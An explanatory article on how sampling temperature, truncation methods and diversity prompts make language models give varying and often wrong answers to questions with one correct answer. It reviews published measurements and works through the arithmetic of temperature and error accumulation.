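# Wrong and Invented Answers When Diversity-Promoting Sampling Is Used on Questions with One Correct Answer

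## Sampling, sameness and questions with one right answer

Diversity-promoting sampling is a loose name for the settings and instructions that developers use to make a language model's responses differ from one run to the next. Whether the responses should differ depends on the request. Variation is useful when someone asks a chatbot for a joke five times, but someone who asks five times for a person's date of birth wants the correct date every time.

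Models can repeat themselves when variety would be useful and vary their answers when only one is correct. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows a model giving the same joke all five times it was asked to "Tell me a joke about coffee". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. They used DeepSeek's ordinary app and did not ask for varied answers.

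A developer who is tired of getting the same coffee joke can increase the sampling randomness or instruct the model to give different responses. Either change also affects answers to the birthday question, which already varied even though only one date is correct.

### How a model's output comes to vary

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example of "So long and thanks for", where "all" gets 44 percent, "the" 33, "your" 15 and "that" 8. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the response ends.

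The same loop produces answers to factual questions. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, one would expect "Charles" to be very probable, and "Darwin" once "Charles" is in place. The loop has no separate step for facts, so the program picks the tokens of a date one at a time, just as it does for a punchline.

The rule for picking a token is separate from the model. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) describes greedy decoding as the simplest rule. It always takes the most probable token, so in the textbook example it picks "all" on every run, and in principle the same prompt always yields the same text. The alternative is to sample, drawing a token at random in line with the probabilities, which in the example gives "that" about eight times in a hundred. Because the model conditions on its own earlier output, one unusual draw near the start can change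 the direction of the whole response.

Temperature is a number that adjusts the candidates' probabilities before the draw. A low temperature sharpens them, so "all" is drawn more than 44 percent of the time. A high temperature flattens them, bringing the probability of "that" closer to that of "all". The order of the candidates stays the same. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling behaves like greedy decoding, provided (as the tutorial site Machine Learning Mastery notes) that no tokens tie for the top score.

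Flattening has a cost. Most of a model's vocabulary would be absurd at any given point in a text, and a high temperature gives all of it a somewhat better chance. Developers therefore often combine temperature with truncation sampling, which draws only from a shortlist of probable tokens. Three versions are common:

- Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens. With k set to 2, only "all" and "the" survive, and after rescaling they have 57 and 43 percent.
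- Top-p keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to p. At 0.9, "all", "the" and "your" survive, since together they reach 92 percent.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability reaches a set fraction of the leader's. At 0.1 the bar stands at 4.4 percent, so all four stay.

All three select tokens by probability alone, so a wrong month can still be sampled if the model assigns it a probability nearly as high as the right one's.

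Some providers have recently removed these controls. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores custom values for temperature, top-k and top-p, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page, and Google now requires developers who move to its newer Flash and Flash-Lite models to delete the parameters from their requests. Anthropic removed them from Claude Sonnet 5, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. People who run open-weight models on their own machines can still set these parameters. For everyone else, the prompt is becoming the main way to ask for variety, so its wording matters more than it used to.

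### Why developers want variety

Trained assistants repeat themselves on open-ended requests, a pattern that researchers call homogenization or mode collapse. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured it on 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations with chatbots. They drew 50 responses to each request from each of 25 models and compared the responses using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For 79 percent of model-request pairs, the average similarity between responses exceeded 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. They sampled at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9, so greedy decoding cannot explain the result.

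In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that two responses to the same request will resemble each other anyway because they share a topic and a format, so passing the 0.8 threshold is weaker evidence of sameness than it seems. Among pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, 20 to 32 percent still passed 0.8. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains after the correction, but much less than the headline number suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5 percent of them compared time to a river. They agree that the responses are concentrated but dispute how Jiang and colleagues described and measured the concentration.

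Part of the cause seems to be how developers turn a "base" model, which has learned from a huge body of text, into an assistant. They train it further on human judgments of which responses are better, and Zhang and colleagues argue that these judgments favour familiar text for its own sake. To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of responses from a dataset of human ratings, choosing pairs in which both responses had the same score for correctness. Raters still tended to find the more typical response more helpful, with typicality measured by the probability that a base model gave to the text. The estimated weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

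Even a small weight of this kind has a large effect on what the finished assistant produces. In the standard mathematical account of this training, a parameter β sets how strongly the process holds the assistant to the base model's probabilities. Zhang and colleagues show that, among responses of equal merit, the training raises the base model's probabilities to the power

γ = 1 + α/β

and then rescales them to add up to one. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1. If γ were 3, a joke that the base model produced twice as often as a rival joke would come out of the assistant eight times as often. With γ large enough, the assistant has one joke about coffee.

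The derivation applies when several answers are about equally good. Many jokes about coffee are, so raters choose among them by typicality. The correct birthday is better than the 364 incorrect ones, at least for a rater who checks. Zhang and colleagues present this typicality bias as one cause among several, and their argument gives a reason to want more variation in jokes but not in dates.

Changing sampling settings alone may not restore much variety. When Jiang and colleagues repeated their measurement with min-p at 0.1 and the temperature at 2.0, 61.2 percent of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. They concluded that developers should also address the problem in training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that min-p may be a poor way to raise diversity, and they found that changing the prompt raised it reliably. Developers who want variety thus have good reason to use a diversity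 prompt, an instruction to produce different or diverse responses. Such prompts usually don't specify what should differ.

### What may vary

In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) sort requests into eight categories by which differences between responses a user would find meaningful.

When a question asks for a plain fact, answers should vary only in wording. Jain and colleagues give the example "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?", but this question has two correct answers, since Mexico has the most people and Argentina the most land. A model that alternated between them would not be inventing anything. Adding "by population" would leave only one correct answer, and many everyday questions are similarly ambiguous.

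A mathematics problem has one correct answer but can be solved in different ways. In another of their examples, the task is to find how many divisors 196 has. One solution is to list them (1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 28, 49, 98 and 196). Another is to factor the number as 2² × 7² and multiply three by three, because each prime can appear zero, one or two times in a divisor. Both methods give nine. A student may well want to see both, but a model that answered "eight" for the sake of variety would have given the student a wrong answer. Problems like this one and questions about plain facts are both single-answer tasks, meaning that they have one verifiably correct final answer.

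A small change in wording can give a question many right answers, as in "Name one Spanish-speaking country." Peru and Spain are both correct, and a model could vary its answer across all the Spanish-speaking countries without making a mistake, though Brazil would be wrong. Always repeating one answer is a mild defect for this kind of question. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model directly to name a US state, it answered California 95 percent of the time.

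Nearly everything in a poem can vary, from the form to the point of view, unless the user has fixed it. A poem has no single correct answer, so a request for "something different" carries little factual risk.

Users send a mix of open-ended questions and questions with one right answer. To build their collection of open-ended requests, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 37,426 short English queries that people had sent to GPT-4. After removing greetings and the like, they had 26,070 open-ended queries and 8,817 closed-ended ones, so roughly one in four of the remaining queries allowed only a single valid response. The share will differ from product to product, but a developer who applies one temperature or one diversity prompt to all traffic also applies it to the closed-ended queries. Jain and colleagues warn that researchers who test a diversity method only on tasks where variety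 is welcome will not see its effects on other tasks, which could include confabulation.

### Confabulation and the repeated error

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use "confabulation" for a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it depends on something irrelevant, such as the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random draws. For example, when asked about the cancer drug sotorasib under identical instructions, a model sometimes correctly names the drug's target as KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly names it as KRAS G12D. The two names differ by one letter, and a reader without the background could not tell which answer to trust.

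Often none of the sampled answers is right. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat, a model from Meta, for the function of STARD10, a protein that transports lipids. One response described it as a regulator of a cell-growth pathway. Others described a role in the cell's skeleton or in genetic recombination, and one came closer by mentioning lipid metabolism. All were specific and fluent. When asked which European country has fado as its national music, the same model answered Portugal every time.

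Two responses can be worded differently and still give the same answer, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. Farquhar and colleagues therefore group responses by meaning before measuring how much they vary. They call this measure semantic entropy and use it to flag likely confabulations.

They separate confabulation from errors that a model repeats every time. If the training text is full of a popular misconception, the model may repeat it on every draw. Systematic failures of reasoning can also produce the same wrong answer each time. Comparing several draws can expose an arbitrary error but is little help against a stable one, so the two kinds of error need different remedies.

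Some errors are partly random and partly consistent. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The model was wrong every time, but its answer varied arbitrarily between 2 and 3.

Birthdays are closer to the pure form, and Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation. A model can learn to spell because spelling has patterns, but no pattern connects a person to a date of birth, so a model can only learn a birthday from text that mentions it. Their analysis implies that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. When a model has no firm association between a person and a date, its probability can spread over many dates, and each run can give a different one.

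"Hallucination" is a more common and much broader term than "confabulation". Kalai and colleagues use it for plausible falsehoods in general, including the miscounted letters. Others also apply it to text that departs from a document the model was supposed to summarise. Farquhar and colleagues consider it unhelpful to group errors with such different causes. In the broad usage, hallucinations include all confabulations as well as misconceptions that recur on every draw, which are not confabulations.

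A low temperature can make a model's answers more alike without making them correct. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), who work on industrial uses of language models, note in *Toward Epistemic Stability* that lowering the temperature cannot repair associations that are missing from the model, outdated or wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) summarises a common view that low temperature gives accurate but repetitive output, while high temperature gives more diversity and more errors. This view overstates how accurate low-temperature output is. Under greedy decoding, DeepSeek-V3 would presumably have given Kalai and colleagues the same date three times, and very likely a wrong one.

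When a question has one correct answer, disagreement among sampled answers is stronger evidence of error than agreement is of correctness. If a model gives the same date five times, it may be right or may be repeating one mistake. If it gives five different dates, at least four are wrong, and a user who asks only once sees one of the five with no sign that the others exist.

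## How often models give several answers where one is correct

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for one person, which shows that a model can contradict itself. Jain and colleagues at Meta and MIT measured how often this happens and how much of it comes from developers' attempts to get variety. They mainly studied homogenization, but included factual questions to see whether the methods that reduce it would also change answers that should stay the same. The first version of their study, from September 2025, covered 300 prompts and three models. The revised version, from April 2026, covers 344 prompts and five models, and the older figures are a useful check on the newer ones.

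### The experiment

Three of the models are commercial: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The other two, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, are small open-weight models. All five date from 2024 or 2025, so the results may not apply to current models.

Jain and colleagues collected five responses to every prompt from each model under each of several conditions. To test temperature, they sent each prompt five separate times so that no response could influence another. They used temperatures of 0, 1.0 and 2.0 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0, 0.5 and 1.0 for the other models. They set top-p to 0.9, which cuts off the least probable tokens even at a temperature of 2.0.

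The remaining conditions used two kinds of diversity prompt, both adapted from earlier research. A list prompt asks for five different responses in a single generation. A regeneration prompt is the follow-up "Can you generate a different response?" The researchers sent it repeatedly while the earlier responses remained in the conversation. Both kinds ran at the middle temperature, and neither specified what should differ between responses.

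Of the 344 prompts, 53 are factual questions with one correct answer. Fifty of these come from SimpleQA, a collection of short questions written to be hard for leading models. GPT-4o gets fewer than 40 percent of them right. One of the 53 is which species of *Polymixia* fish is named after the scientist Gloria Hollister. The results therefore mostly concern obscure facts, about which models are often unsure. A model asked for the capital of France would presumably give far fewer different answers, so the averages are not a reliable estimate for everyday questions.

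### Counting distinct answers

Five responses to a factual question will rarely match word for word, even when they give the same answer. The researchers therefore counted only differences that a user would find meaningful, which they call functional diversity. On a single-answer question, two responses count as different only if they give different answers.

To count distinct answers, a language model acting as judge decides whether the two responses in each of the ten possible pairs among five responses give the same answer. A program links the pairs judged the same and puts linked responses into one group, even if two of them are linked only through a third. The number of groups is the distinct-answer count, which ranges from one, when all five responses agree, to five. If a model gave someone's birthday as "3 July", "July 3rd", "15 June", "3 July" and "1 January", the count would be three.

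Jain and colleagues used GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini as judges, each at temperature zero, and averaged the results. Because the same models wrote many of the responses, their judgments needed to be checked against people's. In the revised version of the paper, 22 annotators labelled 105 pairs of responses, one group using a general instruction and the other using the definition for the category in question. On single-answer questions, the group with the definition was unanimous, and the group without it reached 98.8 percent agreement. All three models matched the majority verdict on every single-answer pair. The 105 pairs covered seven categories, excluding mathematics-style problems, so if they were spread evenly, only about fifteen pairs were for single-answer questions. Still, deciding whether two short answers name the same thing is easy, and it would be surprising if the judges were bad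 at it.

The judges were less reliable elsewhere. Across all seven categories, the correlation between their rankings and the annotators' was between 0.83 and 0.88, where 1 means identical rankings of the pairs. For the first version, two of the researchers labelled 225 pairs. They agreed with the judges 78 and 79 percent of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other.

Researchers often use measures of diversity that take less computation, but these work poorly on factual answers. One of them, word overlap, divides the number of words that two responses share by the number of different words in both together, and subtracts the result from 1. One response to the *Polymixia* question states that the species named after Hollister is *Polymixia hollisterae*, and another states that *Polymixia hollisterae* commemorates Hollister's contributions to science. Both give the same answer,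 but they share 8 of 17 different words, so their difference score is 0.53. The score is only 0.29 for "She was born on 3 July" and "She was born on 3 June", which contradict each other but share five of seven words.

Embeddings have a similar weakness, since two sentences on the same subject have similar embeddings even if one detail differs. The embedding measure's correlation with the annotators' majority was 0.80 over all categories but only 0.43 for single-answer questions, where a changed detail matters most. For word overlap, the correlation on single-answer questions was 0.25.

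Diversity measures based on word overlap or embeddings can rank two methods in the wrong order. Gemini gave an average of 2.68 distinct answers to single-answer questions at a temperature of 2.0 and 1.30 under the regeneration prompt, yet both measures rated the regenerated responses as more diverse. A developer who relied on either measure would have wrongly concluded that the regeneration prompt was the greater risk to factual consistency.

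### What temperature did

The table gives the average distinct-answer count on the 53 single-answer questions for the three commercial models. The ideal is 1.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 2.0 | Regeneration prompt | List prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.57 | 2.11 | 2.38 | 2.19 | 1.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.25 | 2.55 | 2.68 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.06 | 1.28 | not tested | 1.60 | 1.17 |

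The number of distinct answers from GPT-4o and Gemini rose with temperature, but most of the increase occurred by 1.0, the setting that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. So the variation is largely present in those probabilities, and a low temperature hides it. The increase from 1.0 to 2.0 was fairly small, perhaps because top-p excluded less likely tokens.

GPT-4o did not reach 1 even at temperature zero, where it should in principle repeat itself exactly. Its wording also varied, with an average difference of 0.29 between responses on the word-overlap measure. The usual explanation is small numerical differences between runs on a provider's servers. Setting the temperature to zero therefore does not guarantee that every user will get the same answer.

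Claude's answers varied least. Its highest temperature was only 1.0, which makes it look steadier than it would if all the models had the same range, but GPT-4o and Gemini both averaged more than two distinct answers even at 1.0. Both small models gave more distinct answers as the temperature rose. Between temperatures of zero and 1.0, Llama's average rose from 1.09 to 1.45, while Mistral's roughly doubled from 1.81 to 3.68, close to a different answer every time.

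GPT-4o gave an average of 2.38 different answers per question, but it probably gave the same answer every time to many questions and four or five different answers to others. The average had a standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, of 0.21. Over 53 questions, that implies a standard deviation of about 1.5, which is very wide for a count that can only run from one to five.

The same experiment included questions with many correct answers, such as "Name one Spanish-speaking country". The judges again checked whether two responses gave the same answer. At a temperature of 2.0, both models gave fewer distinct answers to these questions than to questions with only one correct answer. GPT-4o gave 1.69 compared with 2.38, and Gemini gave 1.88 compared with 2.68. Difficulty is probably part of the reason. A model is much more likely to name one particular Spanish-speaking country than any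 other, but it may be about equally likely to give any of several answers to an obscure SimpleQA question. The September version shows the same order for both models, so the result doesn't depend on one selection of prompts.

### What diversity prompts did

On questions with many right answers, GPT-4o averaged 4.94 distinct answers out of five under the regeneration diversity prompt and 5.00 under the list diversity prompt. On single-answer questions, it averaged 2.19 and 1.94. These prompts separated the two kinds of question much better than temperature did.

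Those last two figures are still about twice the ideal, and Jain and colleagues count them as a failure of general diversity prompts. When they told GPT-4o that the question had a single correct answer, its counts fell to 1.06 and 1.00. But the prompts ran at a temperature of 1.0, and GPT-4o gave 2.11 distinct answers at that temperature with no diversity prompt. Asking for different responses therefore added little or nothing to the variation from ordinary sampling.

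Gemini's answers varied much less with the prompts. It gave 2.55 distinct answers when the researchers sent the question five separate times at temperature 1.0, but only 1.15 when they asked for five different responses in one list. It seems to have changed the wording rather than the answer. Claude, by contrast, gave 1.60 distinct answers under the regeneration prompt, more than at any temperature tested. Mistral gave 3.83 in a list and 1.15 under regeneration. Because the effects differed so much between models, a developer can't assume that a prompt that was harmless on one will be harmless on another.

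The low counts under the list prompts may also understate how much the models' answers vary. Temperature sampling produced five independent responses, but a list prompt produced all five in one generation, so the model could see its first answer when it wrote the second. Gemini might write the same date five times in one list, then a different date five times in the next. Each list would have a count of one, but two users would get contradictory answers. The counts measure the contradictions a single user would see within one conversation. Measuring differences between users would require running the list prompt several times per question and comparing the lists.

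The first version of the study, whose single-answer set also included 13 mathematics problems, gives much the same picture:

- GPT-4o went from 1.21 at temperature zero to 2.10 at 2.0, and gave 1.87 distinct answers under the regeneration prompt and 2.21 under the list prompt.
- Gemini went from 1.25 to 2.37 with temperature, but gave only 1.23 and 1.10 under the prompts.
- Claude again moved little with temperature and most under the regeneration prompt, at 1.55.

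The main change is that GPT-4o's two diversity prompts swapped places. The difference between them is probably noise.

### More answers, about the same accuracy

On the 50 SimpleQA questions, accuracy mostly held steady even when a model gave twice as many answers. GPT-4o was right 37 percent of the time at temperature zero, 36 percent at 1.0 and 38 percent at 2.0. Claude stayed at 17 or 18 percent. Only Gemini's accuracy fell, from 34 percent to 27 and then 25.

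Gemini's decline may well be due to chance. The standard errors are five or six percentage points, and in the September version, which also used 50 SimpleQA questions, Gemini scored 28, 32 and 30 percent at the same three temperatures. Its answers did become more varied as the temperature rose in both versions.

The diversity prompts made no clear difference to accuracy either. GPT-4o scored 30 percent with the regeneration prompt, against 36 percent with ordinary sampling at the same temperature. In the September version, it scored 34 percent with that prompt and 31 percent with the list prompt, against 37 percent without either. GPT-4o's scores were lower with a diversity prompt in all three comparisons, which is mildly worrying, but 50 questions are too few to show whether the prompts reduce accuracy. Claude scored slightly higher with each prompt than with ordinary sampling.

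Answers can vary while average accuracy stays flat in two ways, and both probably contribute. In the first, the answers vary only on questions that the model was already getting wrong. Suppose that GPT-4o answers 38 percent of the questions correctly every time. All of the variation then falls on the other 62 percent, and the model would have to give about 3.2 distinct answers to each of those questions to reach an overall average of 2.38 per question. The equivalent figure at temperature zero is about 1.9. The model would be replacing one wrong answer with several, so its accuracy would not change.

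In the other, gains and losses cancel out. For example, a model might answer one question correctly 70 percent of the time and another 30 percent of the time, with a single wrong answer making up the rest in each case. Greedy decoding, if it picks the likelier answer each time, gets the first question right and the second wrong, for an accuracy of 50 percent. Sampling gets the first right less often and the second more often, and its average accuracy is still 50 percent. However, repeated sampling produces two different answers to each question, while greedy decoding produces one.

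The difference matters to users. If answers vary only on questions the model doesn't know, sampling loses no correct answers, and the disagreement is a useful warning. If sampling corrects as many answers as it makes wrong, some people get a wrong answer where they would have received a correct one, and others the reverse. Average accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases, so one would need the results for each question.

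Consistency also did not predict which model was most accurate. Of the three commercial models, Claude was the most consistent and the least accurate. Llama was a more extreme case, averaging 1.09 distinct answers per question at temperature zero and getting 3 percent of the SimpleQA questions right. Some of this pattern may reflect caution rather than error. If a model replies five times that it doesn't know, a judge would probably put the replies in one group, and a grader would not mark them correct.

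The study does not show how often a model gives incompatible answers to the same mathematics problem. It does report accuracy on 50 competition problems, which hardly changed with temperature in the September version. GPT-4o scored 70, 69 and 67 percent, and Claude and Gemini were similarly flat. But when the judges counted different responses to these problems, they compared methods of solution, and the definition assumes that the final answer is the same. Five solutions that used one method and reached three different totals could therefore count as a single response. The counts are also hard to interpret for weak models. Mistral's rose from 3.15 "strategies" per problem to 4.44 as the temperature went up, though it solved fewer than one problem in ten. It seems more likely that the judges were counting different failed attempts as separate strategies than that Mistral knew four good methods.

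### A prize with two wrong winners

Jain and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about the 2014 Software System Award of the ACM, a society for computing professionals. One response names Hadoop, which processes large amounts of data across many computers, and another names Eclipse, a program for writing code. Both are wrong, because the award went to Mach, an operating system on which later ones were based (ACM, 2015). ACM announced the award in April 2015, which could cause confusion about the year, but *ACM Announces 2014 Award Recipients*, in Communications of the ACM, also gives Mach as the 2014 winner.

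This is confabulation in Farquhar and colleagues' strict sense, since the answers are wrong and nothing in the question favours one over the other. As with the birthdays that Kalai and colleagues studied, there is no pattern for working out the winner from the year, so a model that hasn't learned who won can only give a plausible answer, such as another well-known piece of software.

The example also shows that the number of distinct answers doesn't measure the number of confabulations. Hadoop and Eclipse are both wrong and count as two distinct answers, but Hadoop and Mach would also count as two, even though Mach is correct. Two responses of Hadoop would count as one answer, though both would be wrong. Jain and colleagues warn of confabulation but do not measure how often it happens.

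Their figures allow a rough estimate of how many different wrong answers GPT-4o gave per question in five attempts, counting any refusal to answer as a wrong answer. At a temperature of 2.0, it gave an average of 2.38 distinct answers per question. At most one of these can be right, so at least 1.38 were wrong on average. Since 38 percent of all responses were correct, the correct answer must have appeared for at least 38 percent of the questions, which means that at most about 2.0 were wrong on average. At temperature zero, the same calculation gives between 0.6 and 1.2 wrong answers per question.

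## How a higher temperature turns right answers wrong

In tests by Jain and colleagues, GPT-4o gave more distinct answers as its temperature rose, but its accuracy on SimpleQA hardly changed. Both can happen at once because a higher temperature lowers the probability of the right answer on questions where it was the most likely answer, but can raise that probability on questions where a wrong answer was the most likely.

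### The temperature formula

A language model first gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Temperature divides the scores before that step. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, give the standard formula. At temperature T, a token k with logit l_k has the probability

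P(k) = exp(l_k / T) / Σ exp(l_i / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the division has no effect, and the formula gives the model's own probabilities.

Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, use an equivalent version that starts from those probabilities. They take the logarithm of each probability p, divide it by T and apply softmax. Since exp(log p / T) equals p^(1/T), the formula becomes

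P(k) = p_k^(1/T) / Σ p_i^(1/T)

Sampling at temperature T raises every token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The probabilities are squared at T = 0.5 and replaced by their square roots at T = 2, before rescaling. A token that is 16 times as probable as another at T = 1 is 256 times as probable at T = 0.5 and only 4 times as probable at T = 2.

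Zhang and colleagues use the same arithmetic to explain why assistants repeat themselves, with the exponent γ in place of 1/T. But γ applies to whole responses, while temperature applies to one token at a time.

### Two questions worked through

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. The model gives Canberra a probability of 0.80, and Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane and Perth 0.05 each. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity each answer counts as a single token.

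At T = 0.5, squaring the probabilities gives 0.64 for Canberra and 0.0025 for each of the others. The total is 0.65, so Canberra's share is about 0.98. At T = 2, the square roots are 0.894 for Canberra and 0.224 for each of the others. The four wrong answers together add up to the same value as Canberra, so its share drops to 0.50. Canberra is still four times as likely as any other city, but half of the model's answers are wrong.

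Now suppose that the question is which software won the 2014 ACM award, and that the model prefers a wrong answer. It assigns a probability of 0.40 to Hadoop, 0.30 to Mach (the correct answer), and 0.10 to each of three other pieces of software. Greedy decoding always picks Hadoop, so it is always wrong. Sampling returns Mach with a probability of about 0.32 at T = 0.5, 0.30 at T = 1, and 0.26 at T = 2.

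An answer with probability p is absent from all five draws with probability (1 − p)^5, so it appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^5. Adding up this second probability over all possible answers gives the expected number of distinct answers in five draws.

| | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital: share of answers that are right | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
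| Capital: distinct answers in five draws | 1 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Award: share of answers that are right | 0 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Award: distinct answers in five draws | 1 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

Greedy decoding gives the same answer every time on both questions, and that answer is right for the capital and wrong for the award. Sampling at T = 1 instead produces more distinct answers on both, but it lowers accuracy on the capital from 100% to 80% and raises accuracy on the award from 0% to 30%.

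A mix of such questions can roughly reproduce GPT-4o's results on SimpleQA. If 60 percent of a test's questions were like the capital and 40 percent like the award, the model would score 60 percent both under greedy decoding and at T = 1, while its average number of distinct answers would rise from 1 to about 2.3. The match isn't perfect, because the model would score 72 percent at T = 0.5, and average scores on real tests don't usually rise and then fall like this. The right answer probably ranks far below second on many of the questions that models get wrong.

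### Temperature profiles of real questions

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how the chance of answering each question correctly changes with temperature. They call the resulting curve the question's temperature profile. They used four open-weight models: two sizes of Qwen3, Mistral 7B and GPT-OSS 20B. The questions came from three benchmarks covering programming, mathematics and multiple-choice puzzles about what one character thinks another believes. For each question, they typically drew 1,500 samples at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from as low as 0.075 to as high as 4.2, and graded them automatically.

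Nearly all the profiles had one of two shapes. Some started at 1 and fell steadily towards zero, as on the capital question. Others started at zero, rose to a single peak and then fell, as on the award question, where the peak came at a temperature of about 0.57.

Each profile starts at a success rate of either 0 or 1 because greedy decoding, at temperature zero, gives the same answer every time, apart from outside sources of randomness such as small numerical differences. At very high temperatures, the output is close to random text and the success rate approaches zero. In the invented examples, it would level off at 0.20 because they allow only five answers. If a profile has no more than one peak, only the two shapes are possible between these endpoints.

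Orly and colleagues observed the single peak but did not prove it. Their smoothed curves are not evidence for it, because the fitting procedure allows only one peak. They report that very few questions departed from the pattern, and that most of the departures could have been noise. Their two shapes describe only questions that a model answered correctly at least once in a thousand attempts at its best temperature, because they left out the rest.

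Many of the profiles that started with a success rate of zero at temperature zero peaked at a temperature just above that, often with a high success rate. On these questions the model was close to the right answer, and a little randomness was enough to change its answer from wrong to right. A wrong answer under greedy decoding is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

On other questions the best temperature was higher. On the mathematics benchmark, excluding questions whose best temperature was near zero, the average best temperature for Mistral 7B rose from 0.49 on the easiest questions to 0.70 on the hardest. For GPT-OSS 20B it rose from 0.74 to 0.90, but for the larger Qwen3 model it fell from 1.14 to 0.99.

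None of this helps a developer choose a temperature for a single new question. The developer would have to know whether the model's most likely answer is wrong to predict whether a higher temperature would help, and would have little reason to ask the model if they already knew that.

### The temperature at which a fact breaks down

For each of five models and three collections of factual questions, Fastowski and colleagues selected 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly at temperature zero. They then asked each question ten times at every temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, in steps of 0.2. A fact's breaking temperature is the lowest temperature at which fewer than half of the ten answers are correct.

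Accuracy fell as temperature rose for every model and every collection. The two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, lost accuracy fastest, in some cases more than 60 percent of it. GPT-4o-mini and a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters lost less. Accuracy fell least on questions with a number as the answer and most on questions about people's names. Fastowski and colleagues suggest this is because a name usually takes more tokens than a year, which leaves more places for a wrong token.

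The temperature formula shows what a breaking temperature depends on. Suppose that the right answer has probability p and that there are n wrong answers with probability q each. The right answer's share falls to one half when p^(1/T) equals n × q^(1/T), which happens at

T = ln(p/q) / ln(n)

For the capital question this is ln(16) / ln(4), which is 2. If the same 20 percent of wrong probability were divided among forty cities instead of four, at 0.005 each, the breaking temperature would be about 1.4. Canberra would start at 80 percent in both cases, but flattening the distribution raises the combined probability of forty unlikely alternatives more than that of four moderately likely ones.

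This may partly explain why confidence predicted breaking temperature only loosely. Fastowski and colleagues measured confidence at temperature zero using entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many candidates. The correlation between entropy and breaking temperature averaged about −0.48 for most of the models and only −0.24 for GPT-4o-mini. They calculated entropy from only the ten most probable tokens at each position, which would leave out a long list of unlikely alternatives.

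They combined the two quantities into a robustness score. With entropy H scaled to run from 0 to 1 and breaking temperature t, they calculate

f = (1 − H)(t + 1) − H / (t + 1)

and convert it to a number between 0 and 1 with (f + 1) / (f + 2). Facts that survived every temperature up to 2.0 score 1. The average was 0.76 for the smaller Llama model and 0.94 for the larger Qwen model. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.86, ahead of the Llama model with 8 billion at 0.81, so size alone does not determine how firmly a model holds its facts.

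The study included only questions the model initially answered correctly, so accuracy could not rise above its starting point. This excludes questions like the one about the award. The results show how right answers turn wrong as the temperature rises, but not how temperature affects accuracy on an ordinary mix of questions.

### How errors add up in long solutions

A mathematics solution may be hundreds of tokens long, and one badly sampled token can make the answer wrong. If a solution has n steps and each is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all are correct is p^n. For a 20-step solution, lowering p from 0.99 to 0.97 reduces that chance from 0.82 to 0.54.

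A modest rise in temperature can cause such a drop. Suppose that each step of a solution depends on one token, and that the correct token has a probability of 0.99 and a single wrong one has 0.01. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to about 1.3 lowers the correct token's probability to 0.97. If the same 0.01 is divided evenly among a hundred wrong tokens, the correct token's probability falls to 0.92, and only about 20 percent of twenty-step solutions contain no mistakes.

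The formula p^n is only a rough guide, because steps are not independent. Freeman and colleagues point out that an early misreading of the problem can spoil every step that depends on it, and that one sound early step can keep many later ones correct. The actual chance of a flawless result can be lower or higher than p^n.

The formula also assumes that every mistake leads to a wrong answer, but a model that notices a mistake can fix it. If steps are correct with probability 0.97 and the model fixes half of its mistakes, the chance of success over twenty steps rises from 0.54 to 0.74. Models vary widely in how often they do this. On the two sets of mathematics problems in *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), a test of whether models correct errors, four models scored between 15 and 58 percent at temperature zero. The conclusions were the same at a temperature of 0.6.

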